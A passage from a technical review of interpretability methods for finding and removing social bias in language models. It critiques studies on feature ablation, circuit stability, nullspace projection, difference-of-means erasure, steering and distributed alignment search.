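P(c) is the share of answers with label c, and R(c) is the reference share, which is equal for every gender or race. (The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its normalised figures imply base 2.) With two genders, an even split scores 0 and a profession that always gets the same label scores 1. With four races, the maximum is 2.

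Shan and Mueller chose features in two main ways, attribution and correlation. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much removing a feature would lower the probability of the label the model writes. Correlation picks features whose activation tracks the label, whether or not the model uses them. For each method, they set the top 100 features per layer to zero, apparently in every other layer, for a total of about 2,000 features.

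The last column of the table gives a similar divergence between the education levels the model assigns to each profession and the actual distribution in US labour statistics. A higher value means less realistic answers.

| Features removed | Names recognised | Profession bias | Education divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: none | 94.9% | 0.910 | 1.692 |
| Race: from names, by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | – |
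| Race: from names, by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | – |
| Race: from professions, by attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 | 2.018 |
| Race: from professions, by correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 | 1.565 |
| Gender: none | 87.3% | 0.686 | 1.692 |
| Gender: from names, by attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | – |
| Gender: from names, by correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | – |
| Gender: from professions, by attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 | 2.266 |
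| Gender: from professions, by correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 | 1.650 |

For race, the best set of attribution features cut the bias by 34% and name recognition by only two points. Equally large sets of correlation features raised the bias, and one lowered name recognition by almost 14 points. So the model can keep recognising names when some of its racial stereotypes are gone.

The gender result is much weaker than its 6.1% reduction suggests. Shan and Mueller report that nearly all professions kept the same score, while scores fell by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors. Each profession appeared eight times. A profession the model labels "Male" all eight times scores 1, and switching one answer lowers the score by 0.54, to 0.46. With only seven usable answers, one switch lowers it by 0.59. The three falls add up to 1.67, or 0.041 when averaged over 41 professions, which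 is almost the whole change from 0.686 to 0.644. The reduction may therefore be due to three changed answers out of about 330.

The education task gave the opposite result. Removing attribution features chosen for this task raised the divergence by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969, while removing correlation features lowered it to 1.172. Without the attribution features, the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many professions, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. Its answers for teachers went from 75% "Bachelor" and 25% "Master" to 100% "Bachelor". For counsellors, "Bachelor" rose from 25% to 86%.

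This case also casts doubt on the selectivity of the race and gender results. Removing attribution features chosen for race or gender stereotypes made the education answers 19% and 34% worse, so the interventions spared knowledge of names but damaged knowledge of professions. The model may stereotype professions less because it knows less about them. Removing the education features also lowered gender bias to 0.619, further than removing either set of gender attribution features did, so the education features are unlikely to be specific to education.

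Some of the top features that Shan and Mueller looked up respond to dates, numbers, programming syntax and technical terms. They suggest that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence, and competence as a proxy for race or gender. A simpler possibility is that some of these features help the model write a list in the required format. Shan and Mueller used the perplexity of the output to detect messy formatting. Removing attribution features chosen for gender and professions raised perplexity by 70.5%, but the best race intervention raised it by only 3.4%, so formatting damage doesn't explain the race result. However, when they asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every race intervention increased racial bias and reduced name recognition.

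Their best evidence for a selective effect on gender comes from Winogender, where the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype in 240 of the 720 sentences. Removing attribution features raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, or 24 more correct answers, and left accuracy on the rest almost unchanged. However, removing any of the three other feature sets they tried, including the correlation features, gave 78.3% to 78.9%. Without random features for comparison, it is unclear how much the choice of features mattered.

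### Heads that change between versions of a model

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, found an early example of instability. They applied Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis to several versions of GPT-2 small. They trained one on text with the gendered words swapped to reduce bias, fine-tuned another to detect toxic comments, and gave a third both treatments. The three heads with the largest effects were in layer 0 of the original model, layers 1 and 5 of the debiased model, layer 10 of the toxicity detector, and layer 0 of the model with both treatments. The top neurons stayed in the embeddings and the first layers, but that test favours early layers in any model.

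Jeoung and Diesner infer that debiasing and fine-tuning may change how the heads behave. But Vig and colleagues, using sentences from the same Winobias dataset, had found the strongest heads of the original GPT-2 small in the middle layers. The two studies disagree about the same model, which training can't explain, so at least some of the variation probably comes from how the researchers ran the analysis.

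### No fixed circuit, or a noisy ranking?

If the lists are unstable, the model may have no fixed circuit for the bias and may use different parts for different prompts. Alternatively, it may have a fixed circuit that the ranking method measures too poorly to find reliably.

In tasks unrelated to social bias, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found evidence that both the model and the method contribute to unstable results. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small individually on the "Mary and John" name task, and even these exact effects varied widely between prompts, so that variation comes from the model. The faster gradient methods added errors, and choosing a circuit from the averaged scores amplified small differences.

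If the errors are random and independent of the true effects, the variance of an edge's average score over n prompts is

(variance of the true effect between prompts + variance of the estimation error) / n

Using more prompts reduces both kinds of variation in the average, but a stable average may not describe any single prompt. If one edge matters only for nurses and another only for secretaries, both will rank highly every time, although the model never uses them together. Gradient errors are also often systematic, and adding prompts doesn't remove systematic errors.

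The cut-off k can make a stable mechanism look unstable. Suppose 50 edges have large effects and the next 500 have almost equal, smaller ones. A top-100 list always contains the same 50, plus a nearly arbitrary 50 of the 500. Two such lists share about 55% of their edges, while the top-50 lists agree completely. A researcher should therefore plot the overlap for many values of k.

Different lists of edges can also produce nearly the same intervention. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits of autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and combines their directions into vectors that steer the model away from toxicity or sycophancy. Across two random draws of example prompts, the lists of edges had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, respectively, and their effect on behaviour barely changed. According to the paper,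 averaging the directions of many features makes the exact list of edges less important. A bias may likewise have a stable direction even if its top edges change from draw to draw.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates the effects of drawing new prompts and rewording them. A more accurate gradient method made circuits more consistent across new draws, so noise caused some of the inconsistency. But circuits still often differed between templates, which is consistent with the model using different parts for different wordings.

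Gender bias in GPT-2 small looks more stable than this. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026) compared causal mediation analysis, an automated circuit search and a method that learns which components to mask. The three methods selected strongly overlapping sets of components, which would be unlikely if noise dominated the rankings. Fine-tuning only the selected components on gender-balanced text reduced the bias and harmed language modelling much less than fine-tuning the whole model did. However, all three methods used the same 5,083 prompts, and van der Wal notes that the results are sensitive to the dataset used.

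Gender bias in GPT-2 small probably has a fairly stable set of components, at least for one family of prompts. The evidence for a fixed circuit for nationality bias is much weaker, because small changes in wording altered both the edges and, in the GPT-2 models, the bias.

### What repeated tests would show

Repeating a gradient ranking on the same model and prompts says little about stability, since the calculation has no random step and should return the same list. The researcher has to change something:

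| What changes | What a low overlap suggests |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same templates | Too few prompts, or a cut-off among nearly equal parts |
| Exact patching instead of gradients | Errors in the gradient estimates |
| Paraphrased prompts | Parts that depend on the wording |
| Further training on unrelated text | A mechanism that moved, or backups that took over |

The test with new prompts should come first because it shows how much overlap is possible in the other tests. Méloux and colleagues run it by drawing 100 datasets at random, with replacement, from the original prompts and repeating the whole analysis on each (bootstrapping). Suppose the resulting lists of edges share 60% of their edges. If lists from paraphrased prompts share 55%, the wording hardly matters. If they share 10%, the model probably uses different edges for different wordings. Without the 60% baseline,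 a 10% overlap could mean either that the wording matters or that the lists vary this much anyway.

The overlap between two lists of edges doesn't show whether their differences matter for the bias. To test this, a researcher can remove the edges found with one set of prompts and measure the bias on a paraphrased set. If this reduces the bias as much as removing the paraphrased set's own top edges, the two lists are interchangeable in practice, however few edges they share. If it reduces the bias no more than removing random edges, the first list was specific to the wording of its prompts.

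For models trained from different random seeds, the overlap between their lists of heads is meaningless, because the tenth head in layer 5 of one model has no special relation to the tenth head in layer 5 of another. Researchers can instead compare how concentrated the effects are, using the effective number or the shape of the removal curve. If the bias depends on about six heads in every model, but in different positions each time, then training reliably concentrates the bias in a few heads, and chance determines which ones.

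## Removing one direction compared with removing a subspace

Lists of edges can differ between sets of prompts even when the vectors built from them stay nearly the same, as happened with the toxicity circuits in Gemma-2-2B. Researchers can therefore set aside the components and test how many directions in activation space carry a bias. They remove one direction, then two, then more, and note when the bias disappears.

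### Projection and the rank curve

To delete a direction u of length one, a researcher subtracts the part of each activation vector h that lies along it:

h' = h − (u·h)u

To delete k directions at once, the researcher chooses them perpendicular to each other, each of length one, and makes them the columns of a matrix U:

h' = h − UUᵀh

Uᵀh contains the k components of h along these directions, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector. When k = 1, the formula reduces to the first one. The new vector has no component along any deleted direction and is the same as the old one in every direction orthogonal to them.

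A rank curve plots the bias score against k, the number of directions removed. In an earlier example, a head writes along a separate direction for "nurse", "secretary" and "librarian". If those directions are perpendicular and each occupation has a tilt of 2, deleting them one at a time lowers the average tilt from 2 to 1.33, then 0.67, then 0. If the three occupations share one direction, the average tilt falls to 0 at k = 1.

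The curve needs a second curve for comparison, made by deleting random subspaces of the same rank at the same layers and positions. This control is a weak test at low ranks, because a few random directions hold little of an activation. At high ranks, deleting a random subspace can destroy so much of the activation that it removes the bias too. In a model with 768-dimensional activations, for example, 256 random directions hold a third of an activation's squared length on average.

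Setting a reading to zero can also do unnecessary damage. Suppose activations read about 51 along u for women and 49 for men. Deleting u moves every activation by about 50 to remove a difference of 2. The alternative is to set the reading to the midpoint b between the two groups, here 50:

h' = h − (u·h − b)u

This removes the same difference but moves a typical activation by only 1. Karvonen and Marks use this version in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) because plain deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest the models' unusually large activations may be the reason.

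### How researchers choose the directions

The simplest direction to remove is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations for stereotypically female occupations, subtracts the average for stereotypically male ones and scales the result to length one. Deleting this direction makes the two averages equal. A linear classifier scores an activation h with a weighted sum w·h, so a group's average score is the dot product of w and the group's average activation. After the deletion, every linear classifier therefore gives the two groups the same average score. Making the averages of K groups equal requires deleting at most K − 1 directions, so one is enough for two groups.

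LEACE, a later erasure method, relies on the same condition. Karvonen and Marks summarise its result as showing that linear erasure is perfect when the groups have identical means. But a classifier can still use a threshold to separate two groups with the same mean. For example, if one group always scores 0, and the other scores −1 nine times out of ten and 9 once, both average 0, yet a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, acknowledge that outliers can distort the mean in this way. They propose a multi-dimensional median as an alternative, but recommend the mean in practice because the median takes a lot of computation for long vectors.

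Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method that learns its directions one after another, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Delete the direction the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

R-LACE (2022) searches for the subspace directly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe this kind of search as a game in which one side picks a subspace to delete and the other trains the best classifier it can on what remains. The best subspace to delete leaves that classifier with the highest error.

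### Why the number of rounds is not the dimension of the bias

INLP often takes many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace in word vectors. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated their experiments and found that removing one difference of means had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. When they included a third group of neutral words, they removed two differences. Linear classifiers then identified the group 34.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% after INLP. Guessing among three equal groups would be right 33.3% of the time.

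The gap comes from how the classifiers choose their directions. This experiment uses support vector machines, which maximize the margin between the groups, so the points near the boundary mostly determine the direction. That direction usually differs from the difference of means. If the two are at an angle θ, deleting the classifier's direction leaves sin θ of the difference. At 45 degrees, each round leaves 71% of what remained, so 3% is left after ten rounds, whereas deleting the direction of the difference itself would remove all of it in one.

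A round of INLP can also remove more than one direction. A classifier for three groups can have three weight vectors, and INLP removes the direction of each.

The extra deletions can change a bias score for reasons unrelated to gender. INLP reduced the association between gendered names and words about careers or families much more than deleting the difference of means did. It also raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvements on both measures by deleting the difference of means and then some random directions. A rank curve that keeps falling after the first few directions may therefore reflect only the number of directions deleted, so it needs the random line for comparison.

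The rank also depends on what the researcher wants to erase. Equal averages for all women and all men don't guarantee equal averages for female and male nurses. If the difference between women and men points a different way in each of 28 professions, equalising the averages within every profession requires removing up to 28 directions. In some experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues work toward this stricter goal by training each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

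INLP can also stop too early. Suppose a model places female-coded words at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and male-coded words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups average (0, 0). A linear classifier can at best separate one point from the other three, and a standard training procedure finds no useful direction. INLP would therefore remove zero directions, even though the two coordinates together always identify the group, because their product is 1 for female-coded words and −1 for male-coded words.

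### Gender in word vectors and job biographies

The first well-known attempt to remove a gender direction was made on word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers. As Ravfogel and colleagues recount, Bolukbasi and co-workers (2016) took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main directions among them and removed those directions from words that should be neutral. They also made each neutral word equally distant from the two words in each gendered pair. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) then showed that this hid the bias without removing it, because words with a male or female association were still close to others with the same association. For example, "nurse" could lose its component along the he–she direction and still be close to other stereotypically female words.

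Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove this remaining structure. From the 150,000 most common words in a set of GloVe vectors, they took the 7,500 that leaned most strongly male along the he–she direction, the 7,500 that leaned most strongly female and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing.

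Linear accuracy depended on whether the removed directions were learned, as well as on how many there were. It was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, but still 80.7% after deleting the differences between the words in ten hand-picked pairs, including "mother" and "father".

The he–she direction alone determined which words in this experiment were labelled male, so the perfect starting score was almost guaranteed. Deleting that direction left in place other properties correlated with it. If male-coded words are more often about sport, for instance, a classifier can still use a sport direction to predict the label. INLP deletes such directions too, although some of them may represent topics rather than gender.

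The erasure was also incomplete. A small neural network still identified words' gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after the difference-of-means projection. But a different nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance after INLP. The neighbour problem also persisted. The correlation between a profession's original gender reading and the share of its neighbours that were originally biased male or female fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

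*Shielded Representations* (2023) is one response to the nonlinear traces. It uses the gradients of a neural-network probe to move each vector toward the point where the probe can no longer distinguish the groups. The direction can differ from vector to vector, so the method doesn't remove a fixed subspace and has no rank to plot on a curve.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers that predict a person's profession from a short online biography. For each of 28 professions, they measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised the profession correctly. They then combined the gaps into one score, their root mean square. After 300 rounds of INLP on BERT representations of the biographies, the score fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to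 0.470.

That is a real reduction in a behavioural measure, but it doesn't show that the bias has 300 dimensions. With BERT, Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached a gap of 0.083 and an accuracy of 75.2% using the difference of means. They list 0.065 and 74.7% for INLP, which is a lower gap than in the original paper. With FastText, another text representation, the difference of means did slightly better than INLP on both measures. Most of the removable gap in these classifiers seems to lie along very few directions, and about half of the original gap remains after either method.

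### Hiring decisions in larger models

Karvonen and Marks edited single directions in models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They asked Gemma-2 27B, two Gemma-3 models and Mistral Small 24B whether to interview a job candidate, changing only details that suggested the candidate's race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias. With simple prompts, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. When the prompts also described a real company and its culture, the difference reached 11 points in Mistral. In every model that became biased, the bias favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

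The researchers calculated one direction for race and one for gender in each layer, using short synthetic scenarios from another dataset. While the models judged real résumés, the researchers set the values along both directions to their midpoints at every layer and token position. The remaining bias was typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Bias also fell when the only hint of race was a college alumni network, such as Howard's or Morehouse's as opposed to Georgetown's or Emory's. The scenarios used to calculate the directions didn't mention these colleges, so the directions seem to capture something more general than particular names.

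Three of the four models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, accuracy fell by 0.10 points in Mistral, 0.48 in Gemma-2, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of a low-rank explanation of a social bias in fairly large models, but each layer has its own direction, so the intervention may delete many different directions across the network. The main experiments don't include random directions for comparison. They also remove only one direction per attribute in each layer, and Karvonen and Marks leave larger subspaces for future work. The comparison involved only two racial groups, and the difference between two means is always a single vector. With four groups, the same method would give up to three directions.

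The intervention doesn't fully equalise the two groups' averages either. To reduce the drop in MMLU performance in the Gemma-3 models, Karvonen and Marks divide each coordinate of the difference between the averages by that coordinate's standard deviation, which turns the direction slightly. Suppose the difference is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 3. The edit then removes only the component along (1, ⅓), which leaves 20% of the squared difference. A new probe might still predict race from the edited activations, even though the hiring decisions barely depend on race.

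Hiring also differs from the nurse prompt in what the direction represents. A résumé gives the model information about the candidate's race, and the intervention blocks that information. The nurse prompt doesn't state a gender, so the model infers one from a learned association. Deleting a gender direction would suppress that inferred gender, but also the gender stated in "The woman said that". Karvonen and Marks say they aim to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, and that a model may keep its general associations, such as the one between nurses and caregiving.

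Removing a subspace doesn't necessarily work better than removing one direction. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Nguyen and Tan (2025), who erased a learned race subspace from Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Bias fell by only about half, and the subspace worked poorly with other prompt templates. The models and methods differ, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of directions removed.

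### A rank curve on formal languages

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compares deleting one direction with deleting many, using matched random subspaces. The tasks involve formal languages rather than social bias. In Parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S3, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged, which gives six possible answers. In Dyck-2, it reads two types of brackets and outputs how deeply they are nested. The main experiments cover five architectures, including transformers, each with four layers and activations 128 numbers long. Jiang trained every combination of task and architecture four times.

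Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang deleted all the directions used by a multiclass probe. The deletions disabled the original probes but left the answer in the activations.

A two-number example explains this. Let y be the answer, either 1 or −1, and let the model store it twice, as h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads only the first number. Its direction is u = (1, 0), and deleting that direction gives

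h' = (y, y) − y(1, 0) = (0, y)

The old probe now always outputs zero, but a new one can recover y from the second number without error. The model's accuracy collapses if the rest of the model uses the first number and stays the same if it uses the second. Since y is still in the activations either way, neither result shows whether the model depends on it.

In the same example, the result depends on which direction is deleted. The average activation is (1, 1) for one answer and (−1, −1) for the other, so the difference of means points along (1, 1)/√2. Deleting that direction leaves (0, 0) for both answers, which removes both copies. The answer therefore has rank one here, even though deleting the probe's direction doesn't erase it. Parity also has only two answers, so deleting the single difference-of-means direction would make their averages equal. Jiang's experiments delete the probes'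 directions, so they don't show how well deleting the difference of means would have worked.

Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 directions inside the running model. The table shows what share of their above-chance accuracy the models lost. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the five architectures' averages. The ranges for removing one direction on Parity and S3 also cover strings longer than those in training.

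| Task | One direction | 32 directions | 32 random directions | All INLP directions | Equal number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0–4.9% | 37–98% | 0% | 46–97% | 0–2.4% |
| S3 | 0–4.9% | 25–73% | 0–0.5% | 85–98% | 0–3.9% |
| Dyck-2 | about a third (transformer) | 56–83% | 1–28% | 70–93% | 31–64% |

On Parity and S3, deleting one direction lowered task performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting all the INLP directions lowered it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%. A researcher who tested only one direction would have concluded that the models hardly use these representations. The exception was Mamba on Parity, where the drop averaged 46% and varied widely between training runs. In one run, 23 deletions reduced the probe to chance, but the model still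 solved the task.

An appendix to Jiang's paper is hard to reconcile with the small losses from removing one direction. In a comparison with random directions of similar variance, the appendix reports average drops on Parity of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The difference between removing one direction and removing many may therefore be less extreme on Parity than the main results suggest, although removing the subspace still caused a much larger drop in the transformer, at 95%.

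In the Dyck-2 experiments, INLP removed 100 directions from each architecture's activations, which have only 128 dimensions. Removing 100 random directions reduced the models' performance by 31% to 64%, so much of the drop after INLP may be general damage. Jiang therefore compares results at a shared rank of 32. At that rank, removing random subspaces reduced performance by less than 4% in the transformer and the two Mamba models, but by 14% and 28% in the two recurrent networks, so the evidence from the recurrent networks is weaker.

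The random subspaces match the INLP subspaces in number of directions but not in variance. Many probe directions carried tens of times as much variance as a random one. For single directions, Jiang ran a control with similar variance, and it caused almost no loss, so variance alone probably doesn't explain the main result. A control with similar variance for whole subspaces would make the case stronger.

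A direction with too little variance causes the opposite problem. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one. Deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%, but that is almost no evidence about whether the model uses the answer. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the direction has less than three times the variance of a random one. An auditor could apply this rule before reporting that a gender direction has no effect.

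Erasure was also often incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. One recurrent network on Parity lost 97% of its accuracy above chance after the deletions, even though a new probe could still recover the answer with 86% accuracy. Missing information therefore can't fully explain the network's failure.

Erasure was harder still in wider pretrained models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on Parity and deleted up to 256 of their 768 directions. Pythia lost 71% and Mamba 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces. But only 4 of the 16 runs over Parity and Dyck-2 reached chance within the 256-direction limit. On Dyck-2, Pythia lost 42% even when the deleted subspaces were random.

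INLP removes only what linear probes can read. Before the deletions, a small neural network read the answers at most 0.75 percentage points better than a linear probe at the layers that mattered most, so it is unlikely that much of the answer was available only to nonlinear probes. A nonlinear trace could still remain in any of these models after the linear one is removed, as happened with gender in word vectors. Amnesic probing, an earlier method, uses the same kind of erasure to test which information a model depends on.

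A model can't solve Parity without representing the parity so far, but it can still predict text well without a gender stereotype. A bias may therefore occupy fewer directions than the answer to a task on which the whole model was trained.

### One direction in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) deleted a difference-of-means direction from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. He studied a choice between two kinds of response, not a social bias. Given mildly awkward requests, such as writing a message with an unkind premise, the model asked a clarifying question on 42 of 100 prompts and usually answered the rest. Jalal-Kamali calculated the difference between the average layer-40 activations for the two outcomes on 50 prompts, then deleted that direction at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other 50.

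The share of clarifying questions fell from 42% to 18%, and from 46% to 10% when the two halves were exchanged. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result didn't depend much on which prompts supplied the direction. As a control, deleting a random direction left the rates at 38% and 46%, although it changed the wording of most responses.

Removing one direction therefore reduced the behaviour by 57% in the first test and 78% in the second. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction carries most but not all of the behaviour. The experiment removed only one direction, so the remainder could lie along a second direction, come from a backup mechanism or reflect error in the estimated direction. Some error is likely, because the estimate used only 50 prompts for a direction in 8,192 dimensions. The random control is also lenient, as controls that use a single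 random direction usually are.

The number of directions needed to remove a behaviour can also vary between models. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) found this for refusal in three model families.

Removing more directions can cause more side effects. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They represented each behaviour, or category of it, by a subspace of rank two, because higher ranks had more side effects. Even at that rank, deleting the subspace for one category often changed the model's preferences in others, sometimes by as much as in the target category. Deleting one category's subspace could also change another category a great deal even when the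 reverse deletion had little effect. A rank curve for bias should therefore show general ability and factual gender at each rank, alongside the bias score.

### Removing a subspace inside attention heads

Researchers can also choose both which components to edit and which directions to remove from them. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) introduces ROBIN, a method that selects up to 20 heads and removes four directions from the output of each. In GPT-2 small, a head's output has 64 dimensions, so ROBIN leaves 60 unchanged.

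Jahan ranks the heads by how sensitive the model's predictions are to their attention weights on WinoBias sentences with "he" and "she" swapped. For each chosen head, ROBIN subtracts the head's output at the pronoun in one version of a sentence from its output in the other. It does this for up to 400 pairs and collects the differences in a matrix. A singular value decomposition of the matrix finds the four perpendicular directions that account for most of the differences, and ROBIN projects them out whenever the model runs.

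The gap in the table is the average absolute difference between the probabilities of the original and swapped pronouns, multiplied by 100. The comparison method zeroes 20 whole heads chosen from a very similar ranking. Lower perplexity is better, but BERT and DistilBERT predict masked words, so their perplexities aren't comparable with those of the GPT-2 models.

| Model | Gap: original | Gap: ROBIN | Gap: heads zeroed | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: ROBIN | Perplexity: heads zeroed |
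|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.51 | 2.15 | 13.56 | 14.48 | 25.16 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 19.14 | 20.73 | 12.11 | 11.98 | 13.43 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 6.95 | 4.49 | 126.23 | 135.29 | 311.88 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 9.78 | 10.50 | 71.35 | 75.59 | 96.31 |

In three of the four models, deleting four directions per head reduced the gap about as much as zeroing the heads. In DistilGPT-2, it reduced the gap about three-quarters as much. Zeroing the heads harmed ordinary prediction far more, especially in the two smaller models. These heads therefore seem to contribute to the gap mostly through a small part of their output, and a head that matters for a bias can also have many other functions.

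The experiment gives less reason to call that part a bias subspace. ROBIN learns it from how heads' outputs change between "he" and "she", so it may contain information about factual gender as much as any stereotype. The gap also includes every difference between the two pronouns, such as a general preference for "he" unrelated to professions. On StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, BERT and both GPT-2 models moved slightly further from neutral after the intervention.

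Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap, and acknowledges that this may overstate the benefit. Jahan didn't compare the chosen directions with four random ones in each of the same heads, which would show whether the choice of directions matters. Jahan chose four directions per head after trying one, two, four and eight on BERT, but published results only for four, so we can't tell whether one per head would have worked as well.

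## Writing into a direction or a subspace

Every edit in the previous section deletes something from the activations or sets it to a neutral value. Researchers can also write a value into a direction and see whether the bias appears. The simplest way is steering, which adds a fixed vector v to the activation h with a strength α:

h' = h + αv

A subspace swap uses two prompts, a base and a source. It replaces the part of the base activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part of the source activation. With the subspace's directions again as the columns of U,

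h' = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

A researcher can also keep only the part in the subspace and set everything else to an average μ:

h' = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Deletion tests whether a subspace is necessary for the bias, while these three operations test whether it is sufficient.

### Why steering doesn't measure rank

In the earlier example, a head writes along a separate direction for each occupation: (2, 0, 0) for "nurse", (0, 2, 0) for "secretary" and (0, 0, 2) for "librarian". It writes (0, 0, 0) for "person". Three later neurons each read one coordinate and pass it on if it is positive. The sum of their outputs is the tilt toward "she", which is 2 for every occupation. Adding (2, 0, 0) to the activation for "person" also gives a tilt of 2, so a single vector reproduces the full bias even though the model's bias has rank three.

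Subtracting the vector is more informative. For "secretary" it gives (−2, 2, 0), and the tilt is still 2. However, a vector that acts on a later layer might lower the tilt by 2 on every prompt. Nurses would go from 2 to 0, but engineers would go from −2 to −4, so the gap between the two occupations would still be 4. Deleting a direction they share could instead bring both to 0.

For small changes, steering with strength α changes the score by about α times the dot product of v and the score's gradient, so almost any vector can change the score if α is large enough. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the gradient, positive or negative, so it needs about 64 times the strength of the best direction for the same effect. Steering is better evidence when activations stay within the model's natural range, which they did not when Ahsan and colleagues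 had to double them to change patients' gender.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) gives an example of a natural range for partisanship. Its probe measures one direction at layer 18 of a language model. Democratic tweets average −0.086 along it and Republican tweets 0.080, a gap of 0.166. If a steering vector moved the probe's reading by 5, the change would be 30 times that gap.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered the political slant of Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 US politicians and recorded the output of every attention head. For each head (1,024 in Llama-2), they trained a separate linear probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which summarises a voting record on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

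The most predictive heads were mainly in the middle layers, and nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones. The same probes predicted the slant of news outlets when the models imitated outlets instead. Intervening on sets of predictive heads made the models' answers more liberal or more conservative, with no change to the prompt.

The number of heads steered doesn't measure rank, though. Each head writes to the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so fixed vectors added to heads in the same layer sum to one fixed vector in the stream, whether five heads are steered or 20. The number also depends partly on tuning. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a similar method, chooses both the number of heads and the steering strength by experiment.

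The probes can't show that political slant lies along a single direction. DW-NOMINATE has several dimensions, but Kim and colleagues used only the first, and a linear probe for a single number always gives a single direction. The prompts also ask the model to imitate someone, so steering may change whom it imitates rather than the slant it shows when nobody has asked it to take a side.

### Distributed alignment search

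Subspace swaps allow a more precise test because the hypothesis predicts what each swap should do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that learns which subspace to swap, called distributed alignment search (DAS). Applied to the nurse bias, it would work as follows:

1. State a hypothesis about an intermediate variable. Here, the model infers a gender from the occupation and uses it to choose the pronoun.
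2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
3. Run the model on a base prompt, "The engineer said that", and a source prompt, "The nurse said that", and record both activations.
4. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, then rotate the result back.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the prediction, which is that "she" is now more likely than "he".
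6. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts, using gradient descent to adjust R until the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the output matches the prediction.

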